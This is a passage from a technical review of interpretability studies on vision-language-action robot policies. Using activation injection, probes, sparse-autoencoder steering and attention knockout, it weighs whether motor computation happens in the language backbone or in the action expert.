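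The comparison is weakened by a difference in how the researchers intervened on the models. In the other models, they overwrote the full residual stream at a layer. SmolVLA's software runs the parts of each layer separately, so they could overwrite only what the layer's feed-forward part adds to the stream. After backbone injection, the stream still holds information about the destination task from the layer's attention and from earlier layers. In a related test, the researchers patched only these feed-forward outputs in early backbone layers to supply a missing instruction, and all 50 attempts failed. The 25.6% could reflect a weak intervention, and the stalling could come from mixing two tasks' signals in one network.

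The pattern also varies between benchmarks. On MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated tabletop tasks, injection made SmolVLA follow the source only 12.4% of the time. The policy retained most of its destination behaviour, from 89.7% on the easy tasks down to 73.8% on the very hard ones.

Results from linear probes agree with those from the SmolVLA injections. Grant and colleagues trained probes to predict the true physical state from SmolVLA's internal vectors, and divided each probe's accuracy ($R^2$, the share of variation it explains) by that of an oracle predictor. The ratio was 0.58 for the expert and 0.13 for the backbone, even though the expert's vectors are only half as wide. On π0.5, a probe correctly identified the task's goal 76.4% of the time from the backbone's vectors and 62.6% of the time from the expert's.

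Each of these comparisons covers only half of the proposed division. The SmolVLA probes recover state information better from the expert, and the π0.5 probes recover goal information somewhat better from the backbone. For π0.5, the team reports an $R^2$ of 0.45 for predicting state from the expert but no matching figure for the backbone, which receives the joint positions as text. Finding state information in the expert also doesn't establish that motor computation happens there. The expert's vectors describe a movement that will soon change the state, so a probe might recover the state from them even if the policy worked out the movement in the backbone.

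In GR00T N1.5, setting the output of any one of the action module's 16 layers to zero reduced success to 0%. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the module performs most of the motor computation. But zeroing a layer's full output also deletes everything earlier layers added to the residual stream. OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate expert, failed just as completely when the team zeroed single layers of its backbone. In SmolVLA, where the intervention removes only the feed-forward contribution, zeroing one expert layer lowered success on the object-moving tasks from 87.6% to 76.5% on average.

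### The same injection on a physical arm

The team repeated the π0.5 experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They fine-tuned the model on 335 human-controlled demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary trials. They used two of the tasks for the injections, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one. They gave the robot the instruction for one task while overwriting expert layers 16 and 17 with vectors from the other. Observers judged which task the arm performed.

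| Trials in which the arm performed the source task | Injecting block stacking | Injecting the plush toy task |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded vectors | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight trials where injecting the plush toy task did not work, the arm still reached for the toy first. It turned to something else only after failing to grip the soft material.

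The researchers then moved the source object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. With injection, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials, 25 for each task, and closed on nothing or picked up the wrong block if one was there. When the researchers swapped the two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but with the colours reversed. Without injection, the policy reached for the moved object when given the source instruction. Grant and colleagues conclude that the expert holds a motor program tied to absolute positions in the workspace.

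### Why late injection amounts to playback

A result in an appendix to the same paper changes how to read the 50 trials. In the architecture Driess and colleagues describe, a single linear projection turns the expert's output into the predicted direction from noise to movement. Once the researchers overwrite the output of the last expert layer, layer 17, at every denoising step, the cameras, the instruction, the backbone and the first 17 expert layers can no longer affect that direction. Overwriting layer 16 as well makes no further difference.

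The consequence follows from the update rule. Let $v_k$ be the direction recorded at denoising step $k$ of the source run, $\epsilon_{\text{src}}$ that run's starting noise and $a_{\text{src}}$ its final action chunk. With ten steps of size 0.1,

$$a_{\text{src}} = \epsilon_{\text{src}} + 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k$$

The injected run uses the same directions but starts from its own noise, $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$, so it ends at

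$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} + 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k = a_{\text{src}} + (\epsilon_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_{\text{src}})$$

Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation that if the noise matches, the output is exactly the recorded action. With fresh noise, the errors in two draws were 2.18 and 3.73, compared with an action size of 1.03. They therefore reused the source's noise on the physical arm. They did not reuse it in the main simulation experiments, so leftover noise may have caused some of the failures at the destination task there.

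On the UR10e, then, injection replayed a recording of the arm's commands. Any such recording, even one made by guiding the arm by hand, would take the arm to the object's original position after someone had moved the object. The 50 out of 50 result therefore follows from the intervention and is not evidence that π0.5 normally plans its movements in fixed coordinates. The uninjected policy reached for the moved object, which is evidence against a completely fixed plan. Playback also predicts the team's finding that all 54 test runs still followed the source after a tenfold cut in fine-tuning data.

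LIBERO-PRO provides separate evidence that π0.5 depends on familiar positions. In its tests with moved objects, the policy's success rate falls from 92–98% to 8–38%. But this is a behavioural result, and either network could be responsible.

Playback also cannot show which network computed the movement. In the two-weight example from the discussion of stopped gradients, the trained network produces 6 from an input of 4 whether the expert triples the backbone's value or passes it on unchanged. If an experimenter records that output and writes it over the output for an input of 2, both versions again produce 6, although the computation happens in different places.

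The same thing happens in a real policy, OpenVLA-OFT. Researchers injected vectors at its first layer, its last layer, three layers in between, and all layers at once. On the LIBERO tasks that share one scene but have different goals, every run outside the tie band followed the source, wherever the vectors were injected. The policy can't have computed the whole movement separately at each of those layers, but overwriting the full stream transfers the movement at any layer that carries all the relevant information.

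If a researcher replaced π0.5's entire key-value cache with the source run's cache and matched the noise, the expert would also produce exactly the source movement, because it has no other information about the situation. The researcher could argue just as well from this override that the backbone computes the movement. Neither experiment would show where the computation happens, because both would transfer only its result.

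A more informative test would overwrite only the early expert layers, or only the first few denoising steps, while the cup stood in a new place. The remaining layers and steps could still attend to the current scene. If the arm corrected its path, they would still be computing part of the reach. If it went to the old position, the overwritten states would already have determined the target, though the target might have come from the backbone.

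### What the controls establish

The random-direction control rules out the possibility that any large disturbance in the last layers sends the arm to the source position, so the content of the recorded vectors matters. But the control does not show whether those vectors already encode a finished movement or the expert still has to compute one from them.

The moved-object control rules out visual tracking during injection, because a robot that still used its cameras would have followed the object at least some of the time. It also rules out incoherent movement, because the arm made smooth and complete reaches. But playback would also produce smooth, complete reaches that don't follow the object, so the control cannot distinguish playback from a motor program inside the expert.

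Weaker injections leave the live scene some influence. Grant and colleagues blended the recorded and live vectors at layers 16 and 17 in different proportions, with 35 runs for each:

| Share of recorded vectors | Runs that followed the source | Runs that completed the destination task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 34 |
| 25% | 4 | 19 |
| 50% | 34 | 3 |
| 75% | 35 | 5 |
| 100% | 35 | 4 |

The 25% blend mostly damaged the ordinary movement, while the 50% blend was enough to redirect it. The researchers interpret this as a gradual bias on the expert's trajectory rather than a program that switches on only at full strength. However, the vectors are so close to the output that mixing two sets of them roughly mixes two movements, regardless of where each originated.

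Injections into the backbone provide a different kind of evidence, because the expert still has to run afterwards. The team gave π0.5 an empty instruction and injected backbone vectors from runs with the correct one. This recovered 88% of the success lost without the instruction on tasks with different goals, 69% on object-moving tasks and 62% on tasks that test spatial relations. With 50 runs per group, the last result could be due to chance ($p = 0.13$). In a more selective test, they edited the backbone only at the positions of the instruction tokens. This restored the goal in four of five policies (all but OpenVLA-OFT), while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not.

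These controls show that the backbone helps choose the movement. The expert is still necessary because it turns the restored states into actions. But the researchers computed each selective edit from runs in the same scene with the correct instruction, so the edit might contain only the identity of the goal, such as "the bowl", or it might also contain the direction in which the arm should reach. Either would restore success in that scene. If the edit also contains the direction, some of the motor information would already be in the backbone before the expert runs.

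## The case that motor information stays in the backbone

A backbone insulated from the expert's gradients learns about movement from its own loss. Driess and colleagues describe the discrete action tokens as a substitute for the expert's training signal, and insulation without such tokens ranked last in every comparison that included it. If the expert can learn only from a backbone that already predicts actions, much of the motor information may form in the backbone, and the expert may mainly decode it.

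The token loss demands a lot of the backbone. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the tokens for one action chunk and $o$ the observation. The backbone predicts each token from the observation and the tokens before it, and its predictions multiply to

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1},\,o)$$

A backbone trained to predict action tokens assigns a probability to every movement the tokenizer can express, so if it predicts the tokens well, it is already a complete policy. π0-FAST controls robots this way. According to Driess and colleagues, the backbone of the original π0.5 also learned first from FAST tokens alone. Its developers added an expert with random weights only in the final stage, although they then let the expert's gradient into the backbone.

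The expert's best first prediction is the average movement for the observation, minus the noise. If the backbone's keys and values already contain this average in a simple form, as the decoder view holds, the expert only has to subtract the noise, choose between options such as left or right of the bottle, and restore the detail that the tokenizer rounded away.

Frozen backbones scored 0% on shirt folding, which fits this view but has another possible explanation. Those backbones had not trained on action tokens or robot camera images. They may have failed to represent where the sleeve was, in which case the expert lacked visual information rather than a plan for the movement. Better evidence has to come from the backbone's internal representations.

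### Features for the phases of a task

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) examined two released versions of π0.5 that they describe as insulated, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and one on DROID. They ran 1,693 LIBERO and 2,000 DROID recordings through the models and saved the residual stream after layers 0, 5, 11 and 17 of each network.

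At each moment the backbone has several hundred token vectors, most of them for image patches. The team averaged these into one vector, then centred and rescaled it to give $\tilde{x}$. Their sparse autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}_{100}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\tilde{x})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

$\mathrm{TopK}_{100}$ keeps the 100 largest of 2,048 numbers and sets the rest to zero, and $\mathrm{ReLU}$ sets any remaining negative ones to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the residual stream, and each entry of $z$ gives the strength of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices so that the weighted sum of the active directions, $\hat{x}$, comes close to the original vector. The team used only as many features as the vector has dimensions, because many features never activated in larger dictionaries. When they repeated training from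 different random starting points, the strongest features for an example episode reappeared with similar timing.

Three features from layer 5 of the LIBERO version track the stages of a pick-and-place task. F128 becomes active as the gripper moves into position above an object, and strengthens as the object moves to the centre of the wrist camera's view. F1129 activates at the grasp and again when the robot puts the object down, so it activates twice in a task with one object and four times in a task with two. F1902 is active between the grasp and the release, and its strength rises roughly in a straight line as the arm carries the object towards its destination. Each feature appears in more than 99% of episodes, whatever the scene or object.

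To find out whether the policy uses a feature, the researchers *steered* it, which means adding its direction to the residual stream while the robot works:

$$y' = y + \alpha v$$

Here $y$ is the vector at a token, $v$ is the feature's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They added the same vector at every token, from the tenth timestep to the end of the episode. Because the output of layer 5 is the input of layer 6, the change reaches the expert through the keys and values of layer 6 and every later layer.

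The team steered each feature in three tasks. When they steered F128, the simulated robot approached the object it was supposed to pick up and then hovered above it. When they steered F1902, it skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, and in one task it ran into the basket and pushed it away. These effects are causal because the team changed only the backbone, and the arm's behavior changed in the way each feature's timing had suggested.

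The same F128 vector worked in tasks with different objects in different places, and one fixed direction cannot contain the route to all of them. Steering therefore seems to have set the phase of the task, such as "line up with the object", while the location came from the rest of the policy's internal state. F1902 carries a little more, because its strength also reflects how near the arm is to its destination. But that strength is a single number, whereas an action chunk for LIBERO has 350 numbers (50 actions of seven numbers each).

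The DROID version has a feature, F586, that is closer to a motor command. It is active when the gripper pinches something thin, such as the edge of a plate or a sugar packet, and about half as active when the gripper holds a can or a block. Swann and colleagues interpret the feature as encoding how far the gripper is open. They did not report steering it, so the feature might reflect only the shape of the object in view.

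### Steering at different depths

The researchers also measured how far steering moved the gripper at each depth. They picked ten random features per layer and added each one at the same strength in five episodes. Steering early expert layers moved the gripper by far the most, and steering backbone layers moved it less than steering expert layers at the same depth.

This comparison favours the expert only weakly. The expert's vectors are half as wide, and a vector of the same length may disturb one network more than the other. Many random features also have nothing to do with movement. Steering in layer 17, the backbone's last layer, had exactly zero effect because the architecture never passes that layer's output to the expert.

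In an appendix, Swann and colleagues compare when the strongest features are active in each layer. The late backbone layers resembled the expert's layers more than they resembled the early backbone layers. In both, features switched on and off around each grasp. They attribute the resemblance to the action tokens, which the late layers help to predict. This is the paper's most direct support for the decoder view, but it is a visual impression from plots of single episodes. The backbone and the expert could also show the same timing because both respond to the phase of the task.

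It is unclear how much of this structure comes from learning actions. As a baseline, the team trained an autoencoder on an image encoder that had never processed robot data, and found no features tied to events such as grasps. They concluded that the features emerge during robot training. But this baseline compares an image encoder with layer 5 of a language model. The pretrained PaliGemma backbone may already have distinguished a hand above a cup from a hand holding one, and a baseline from the same layer of that model would have tested this.

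### Interpretable and memorized features

Swann and colleagues inspected a random sample of 120 features and judged 95 (79%) to be interpretable, meaning that their activity consistently matched a recognisable event or visual state. Of the 80 features from π0.5's backbone, 65 were judged interpretable, with 35 of 40 in layer 5 and 30 of 40 in layer 11. The other 40 features came from OpenVLA, an older policy without an action expert.

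However, most interpretable features are not motor features. A feature that is active throughout one recording of one kitchen also counts as interpretable, because a person can tell what it responds to. The researchers call such features *memorized* and call features that respond to the same event across many scenes *general*. They labelled 30 features by hand and trained a classifier on them for each dataset. Across the four backbone layers, it classified 97.4% of features as memorized in the LIBERO version and 89.2% in the DROID version. In layer 5 alone, the shares were 98.4% and 94.9%.

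These percentages probably overstate memorization. For LIBERO, the classifier gives the probability that a feature is general as

$$P = \sigma\big(-4.20 + 1.89\,\bar{o} + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,\bar{a} - 0.36\,\bar{\ell}\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\bar{o}$ is the average number of times the feature switches on per episode, $c$ is the share of episodes in which it appears, $\bar{a}$ is its peak strength and $\bar{\ell}$ is the share of the episode for which it stays on. Feature F1939 is active when the arm is in its starting pose. It appears in 73% of episodes, in all kinds of scenes, but only once in each. Its values are $\bar{o} = 1.00$, $c = 0.732$, $\bar{a} = 0.037$ and $\bar{\ell} = 0.127$, which give $P = 0.27$, so the classifier calls it memorized. Even if it appeared in every episode, $P$ would rise only to 0.37. A motor feature for an event that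 happens once per task, such as opening a drawer, would usually end up in the wrong class.

The memorized features may still affect movement. When Swann and colleagues steered some of them, the arm sometimes drifted in a particular direction and sometimes seemed to repeat behaviour from training. A feature that identifies one familiar scene could indicate which training recording the scene resembles, and the expert would produce the path it had learned for that recording. In that case the backbone would strongly influence the movement without representing its shape.

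### Reading the direction of movement

In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) probed a backbone's internal state directly for a motor quantity, the main direction of the next movement (up, down, left, right, forward or backward). They trained a linear classifier on the last layer's vector at the position just before the action tokens, using 8,000 samples from LIBERO's spatial tasks. They then tested it on 1,500 samples from the same group of tasks and 1,500 from a group with different objects.

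The policies use a backbone with half a billion parameters. One version keeps the backbone frozen. Another, VLA-Adapter, trains it on continuous actions in the ordinary way. Anchor-Align, the team's method, adds two losses to that training. The anchoring loss keeps the backbone's internal vectors close to those of a frozen copy, and the alignment loss trains the backbone to name the direction of the next movement.

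| Accuracy of the direction probe, % | Familiar task group | Different objects |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 43.8 | 22.8 |
| VLA-Adapter | 86.0 | 21.4 |
| Anchoring loss only | 70.7 | 28.5 |
| Anchor-Align | 94.4 | 30.3 |

Guessing among six equally common directions would be right 17% of the time. The frozen backbone does much better on familiar tasks, even though it has learned nothing from actions. An image of the gripper to the right of a bowl, for example, already suggests a movement to the left. Training on actions roughly doubles the accuracy, so an adapted backbone clearly holds explicit motor information.

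The 94.4% is the least surprising figure, because Anchor-Align trains the backbone to express this direction from the same vector. The 86.0% is more informative, since VLA-Adapter is not trained to produce direction words. But both methods let gradients from continuous actions reach the backbone, which insulation prevents. The π0.5 expert also could not use the vector that the team probed, because that vector is the last layer's output.

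With different objects, ordinary training gives no advantage over the frozen backbone. The backbone may have learned associations between particular scenes and directions. Or it may represent direction differently in the new scenes, so that a classifier trained on the old ones no longer works. Training a second classifier on the new scenes would distinguish between these explanations.

Dalal and colleagues also predicted the full seven-number action from each layer's average vector. Anchor-Align's backbone reached an $R^2$ of 0.60 at its best layer. A "co-trained" backbone gained hardly any action information and behaved much like the frozen one. If that result holds for insulated backbones, it is evidence against the decoder view. But the result may not concern insulation, because the paper uses "co-trained" both for its own small re-implementation of knowledge insulation and for MolmoAct,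 a different policy.

### Attaching a light head to a frozen backbone

If a backbone has already computed the movement, a very simple network should be able to turn its internal states into actions. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*. They froze a 4-billion-parameter backbone and trained one of two action modules on top, either a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small network without attention, or an expert in the style of π0. The policies received one camera image and the instruction, but no joint positions.

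Before freezing the backbones, the researchers trained some of them further. One learned to predict discrete action tokens, and another learned to locate objects in images. The table gives success rates on LIBERO's longest tasks.

| Success rate, % | MLP head | π0-style expert |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone trained along with the head | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| Frozen, no extra training | 1.0 | 43.8 |
| Frozen after learning action tokens | 1.4 | 48.2 |
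| Frozen after learning to locate objects | 1.0 | 55.2 |

The light head failed with every frozen backbone, including the one that had learned action tokens. Its success rate also stayed below 2% on two other benchmarks. The same head succeeds when the backbone can adapt to it, so its size does not explain the failure. The frozen states evidently did not encode the movement in a form that a small network could extract. A larger expert extracted enough to succeed about half the time, so it must have done a substantial part of the computation itself.

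Training the backbone to locate objects helped the expert more than training it to predict action tokens did. This suggests that an expert may benefit from a backbone that represents where things are, even if the backbone doesn't compute how to reach them. Action tokens could help for the same reason, since a backbone has to represent a cup's position accurately to predict a reach towards it. The expert can use that position whether or not the backbone also computes the reach.

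The test does not fully represent an insulated policy. The action tokens came from two large collections of robot recordings, not from LIBERO, and the researchers trained only small adapter matrices and part of the image encoder. An insulated backbone learns the tokens of the tasks it will perform, and all its weights can change, so it might pass the light-head test that these backbones failed. A decisive test would be to freeze a finished insulated backbone, attach the MLP and train only the MLP.

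Frozen backbones can do much better with a different action module. Dalal and colleagues list a score of 84.5% on the same long tasks for a frozen version of VLA-Adapter, whose action head takes input from every layer of the backbone. Driess and colleagues' insulated policy scored 85.8%. The two differ in size, training data and architecture, but the frozen result shows that a backbone without any action training can be enough to do well on LIBERO. The claim that insulation works only because the backbone learns actions is more plausible for harder tasks such as shirt folding.

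### Steering neurons in policies without an expert

An earlier steering study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025), examined policies in which the language model produces the actions itself. Each neuron in the feed-forward part of a layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and the researchers checked which words that vector makes more likely. They then collected neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "low" and held their activity at a constant value.

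The simulations used OpenVLA. The abstract gives the robot model as π0, but the section on robot experiments specifies π0-FAST. Neither OpenVLA nor π0-FAST has a separate action expert. On a real arm, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and the "slow" neurons produced the smallest predicted movements per step. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference compared with no intervention.

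The results show that a network trained on action tokens can connect a concept from language to a property of its movements, but not that an action expert would receive that connection. In OpenVLA, activating neurons for "up" in late layers raised the gripper far more than activating those in early layers. In an insulated policy, the corresponding late computation might happen mostly at the action-token positions, which are absent when the robot runs.

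### From information to control

A backbone can contain motor information that the policy does not use. Swann and colleagues report that steering many features with clear meanings had little or no predictable effect. Dalal and colleagues asked VLA-Adapter's backbone which way the gripper should move next, and its verbal answers matched the policy's actual movement 16.8% of the time, about the rate of guessing. Yet a linear probe could read the direction from the same backbone with 86% accuracy on familiar tasks, so the backbone contained information that its verbal answers did not reflect. Ordinary training had badly damaged this backbone's ability to answer questions, which may explain the mismatch.

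Information about movement also need not be a decision to move. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, define a probe that predicts the result of a candidate action:

$$\psi(F_u(x)) = \langle \lambda(x),\, \gamma_\psi(u) \rangle$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the model's internal state, $u$ is a possible movement, $F_u(x)$ is the physical situation after that movement, $\psi$ is a quantity such as the height of the cup, and $\gamma_\psi(u)$ is the probe for that movement. If a state passes this test, we can use it to predict how high the cup would be after any of a thousand movements, but the state may contain no information about which movement the robot will make.

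The action tokens also limit how much detail the backbone has to learn. Suppose a reach consists of one slow wave of size 8 and a quick correction of size 0.3 just before the fingers close, and the tokenizer rounds each size to a whole number. The tokens record 8 and 0. Even variation between demonstrators would rarely change the second token. If the corrections have a standard deviation of 0.05, the rounding boundary at 0.5 is four standard deviations above their mean. Because the token is almost always 0, the token loss does not train the backbone to represent the correction. In an insulated policy, only the expert is trained to reproduce it.

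### How both views can be true

The two views conflict only if "motor information" means the finished path. Suppose the backbone's keys and values specify that the robot is about to grasp, that the target is the cup, where the cup is, and the arm's current joint positions. A probe could then predict a movement to the left because the cup is on the left. Steering the encoded phase would make the arm hover over the cup or skip it. The expert would still have to calculate the fifty sets of joint targets, and nearly all the evidence above would look the same.

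A simple arm shows how much calculation that can leave. Take two links of 30 cm each, moving in a plane, with the shoulder at the origin. To place the gripper at the point $(x, y)$, the elbow has to bend by an angle $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{x^2 + y^2 - 30^2 - 30^2}{2 \cdot 30 \cdot 30}$$

For a cup at (30, 30), the elbow angle is 90°. If the cup moves 10 cm further out, to (40, 30), the elbow has to open by 23°, and another 10 cm requires a further 40°. Equal changes in the cup's position therefore require unequal changes in the elbow angle. A linear probe could recover the cup's position perfectly from the backbone while another linear probe failed to predict the elbow angle. A real arm has six or seven joints, and it may also have to reach around a bottle.

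How much motor computation is left for the expert depends on what the policy outputs. The LIBERO version of π0.5 outputs changes in the gripper's position, and the simulator's controller computes the joint movements. Much of the path then follows from where the cup is relative to the gripper. The DROID version outputs joint positions, so the policy has to do the conversion itself. With the same information about phase and goal in the backbone, the DROID expert would have more motor computation to do.

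Activation injection into the last expert layers, as Grant and colleagues performed it, cannot show whether the expert is a decoder or a planner, because it replays a finished movement. Researchers could test this by collecting moments with the same phase, the same target and nearly the same cup position, then training a simple probe to predict the remaining differences in the elbow's path from the backbone's keys and values. If the probe predicted them about as well as the expert's first denoising step does, the backbone would already have computed most of the average path. If it failed while a probe on the expert's own layers succeeded, the expert would be computing those differences.

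## What the expert takes from the backbone's keys and values

Apart from noise and the step counter, the π0.5 expert gets all its input through attention to the backbone's keys and values. Motor representations might therefore form in that attention, as the action tokens gather relevant information about the scene. They would then appear in the term $P_{ab}V_b$ of the attention layer's formula, after the backbone's computation and before the expert's feed-forward layers.

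Experiments can show which tokens the expert depends on and at which layers, and they give some idea of what those tokens contain.

### Blocking the images or the text

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied attention knockout to a π0.5 model fine-tuned on LIBERO. They added a very large negative number to selected attention scores before the softmax, which sets those attention weights to zero without changing the model's parameters. In some runs, they stopped the action tokens from attending to the images or the text in the cache. In others, they stopped the backbone's image and text tokens from attending to each other while it processed the observation, so the cache held image and text representations computed independently of each other.

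| Success rate of π0.5, % | LIBERO-10 (longest tasks) | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Expert cannot attend to images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Expert cannot attend to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| No image-text exchange in the backbone | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| No exchange, and expert cannot attend to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |

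Each figure comes from 200 attempts with the block in every layer.

Without the images, the policy fails almost completely. In this set-up, the images have to supply the arm's position as well as the cup's, because the model does not receive the joint positions as text. In a separate test, painting over the gripper in the camera images with the background colour lowered success by 53 percentage points on average. Painting over the rest of the robot lowered it by only 7 points, as did painting the gripper black, which leaves its outline visible. The policy apparently finds its own gripper by sight, so blocking the images removes information about where both the gripper and the cup are.

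Blocking the text barely hurts performance on three of the four task groups. Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 relies mainly on a route from vision to action, which limits the role of language, but the rest of the table suggests a different interpretation.

### How the goal reaches the image tokens

The ten Goal tasks share one scene, so the images do not show whether the robot should, for example, open the middle drawer or put the bowl on the stove. A policy that picked one of the ten tasks at random would succeed about 10% of the time. With both blocks in place, π0.5 has no access to the instruction, and it succeeds 10.5% of the time.

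If the expert cannot attend to the text but the backbone's image and text tokens can attend to each other, success on the same tasks is 96.5%. Also blocking attention between the image and text tokens lowers success by 86 percentage points. The image tokens must therefore already contain the goal when the expert attends to them.

The tokens in π0.5's prefix attend to each other in both directions, so an image patch that shows the stove can attend to the word "stove", and its vector can then mark that patch as the destination. Because the backbone matches the words to the objects in the scene, the expert can find the target from the marked patches without using the words. Language therefore has a large effect on the Goal tasks, but it acts through the image tokens.

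The table doesn't show how much the image tokens encode beyond the target's identity. They might also encode the target's position relative to the gripper, or even the start of a path towards it.

### Why a second block can help

On LIBERO-10, blocking the exchange in the backbone reduces success to zero, but also blocking the expert's access to the text surprisingly raises it to 71.5%.

The double block leaves only the images, so they must be enough to identify most of these tasks. The instructions make this plausible: one task involves a book and a desk caddy, another two moka pots and a stove, and another a mug and a microwave. Shi and colleagues found that changing "butter" to "milk" in one LIBERO-10 instruction lowered success only from 100% to 90%, and concluded that the policy often still performs the task that the scene suggests.

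The zero therefore can't mean that π0.5 needs the exchange to perform the LIBERO-10 tasks. A likelier explanation is that text tokens processed without the images have keys and values unlike any the expert received in training, and attending to them disrupts the movement. Blocking the expert's attention to these tokens removes the disruption, but it doesn't help on the Goal tasks, where the images don't show which task to perform.

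This explanation is incomplete. On the Object tasks, the second block lowered success from 71.5% to 46.0%, so the isolated text tokens still helped there. On LIBERO-10, the double block also did much better than blocking the text alone (39.0%). That gap is nearly seven standard errors and remains unexplained.

The 39.0% result is weak evidence about the role of language, because most of the drop comes from blocking two tokens that carry no meaning. The text in this model consists of the instruction, a beginning-of-sequence marker and a newline. Success on LIBERO-10 was 86.0% when the researchers blocked only the instruction and 57.5% when they blocked only the marker and the newline.

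The beginning marker is an *attention sink*, a token that receives a lot of attention whatever the input. Shi and colleagues found that groups of tokens give it roughly 28–45% of their attention. Because attention weights add up to one, blocking a token that receives 45% multiplies all the other weights by 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The action tokens then receive the other tokens' values with much larger weights, and the expert has never trained on such inputs. The newline could matter because it can attend to the whole prefix and may have stored a summary of it. The experiment blocked the two tokens together, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

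### A few late layers are enough for π0.5

Blocking the images at one layer can be nearly as harmful as blocking them at every layer. Blocking them at the most vulnerable layer cut success on LIBERO-10 to 4%. Shi and colleagues found that attention between images and actions was strongest at layer 14 of 18 (counting from zero), close to the layer where blocking did the most damage.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. The team used scenes with two objects, such as an apple and a banana, and made pairs of inputs that differed in which object the instruction named or in which object lay where. They ran the policy on one input but gave selected expert layers what the backbone had computed for the other. The starting noise was the same in both runs. They then measured how far the predicted path moved. With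 each path written as one long list of positions, let $p$ be the change that patching makes to the path, and $r$ the change that results in the same scene when the instruction names the other object. The score is

$$E = \frac{p \cdot r}{r \cdot r}$$

A score of 0 means patching didn't move the path towards the other object, and a score of 1 means patching moved the path all the way to that object.

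In π0.5, the most effective single layer moved the path more than 35% of the way, and the most effective group of three neighbouring layers moved it more than 70%. MolmoBot gave similar results, with the effect peaking at layer 24 of its 36-layer backbone. The effect was weaker in MolmoAct2, where three layers moved the path just over 40% of the way.

The team then tested this on a real robot by letting the π0.5 expert attend to the backbone only at layers 14 to 16. It succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 of 100 for the unrestricted policy. A test of this size could easily miss a ten-point difference, but the restricted policy clearly still worked. The tasks were simple, such as putting fruit in a basket and stacking bowls.

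The MolmoBot test was larger, with 3,000 simulated attempts per policy. A version trained with access to layer 24 alone averaged 45.6%, against 46.9% for the released policy, which uses all 36 layers. When the team adapted the released policy to use a single layer, the policy scored 44.5% with layer 24 but only 17.8% with layer 12.

The π0.5 result limits how much processing the expert can do. Under the restriction, expert layers 0 to 13 attend only to the action tokens. In the first denoising step those tokens contain only noise, so the expert can process the scene only in its last four layers. Its best prediction in that step is the average path minus the noise. In later steps, the partly denoised movement gives the early layers some information about the scene. Four layers can still do a fair amount of calculation, but the result makes more sense if the keys and values at layers 14 to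 16 already describe the reach in a convenient form.

In the backbone's early and middle layers, patching the noun in the instruction ("banana") changed which object the policy chose. Patching other text tokens in the middle and late layers changed where the arm went. π0.5 also stored this spatial information at image positions, which agrees with the results on the Goal tasks. In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, the attention mask prevents image tokens from attending to the instruction that follows them, so the image tokens can't contain the goal. MolmoAct2 combines image and instruction information at the text positions after the instruction.

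Patching between two objects in different places would redirect the arm whether the backbone had computed the path or only the target's position.

### Choosing the backbone layers in NEO-VLA

Results from NEO-VLA point to early layers instead. Fan, Diao and colleagues (*From Pixels to Actions*, 2026) built this policy on a 40-layer, 2-billion-parameter backbone with no separate image encoder. A small convolutional module turns each 32-by-32-pixel square into a token, and the backbone does the rest of the visual processing. The expert is a flow-matching transformer that attends to cached keys and values, as in π0.5.

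The researchers can choose which backbone layers the expert uses. A *layer map* $(m_1, \dots, m_d)$ assigns backbone layer $m_j$ to expert layer $j$. With the map $(12, \dots, 39)$, for example, the first expert layer attends to backbone layer 12 and the last to layer 39. For each of several maps, they trained one policy with the backbone frozen and another with the action loss training the whole model, then tested each policy 2,000 times on LIBERO.

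| Backbone layers available to the expert | Layers kept in the backbone | Frozen, % | Fully fine-tuned, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–27 | 28 | 94.9 | 94.6 |
| 28 layers spread evenly | 40 | 90.9 | 95.3 |
| 12–39 | 40 | 86.7 | 92.5 |
| 0–13 | 14 | 93.6 | not reported |
| 26–39 | 40 | 89.6 | not reported |

With a frozen backbone, the expert did best with early layers, and the first 14 were almost enough. But adding earlier layers did not always help. An expert limited to layers 26–39 did better than one that used layers 12–39, by about three standard errors.

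The policies with frozen backbones also have high absolute scores on LIBERO, as does the frozen version of VLA-Adapter, even though their backbones have not learned any movements.

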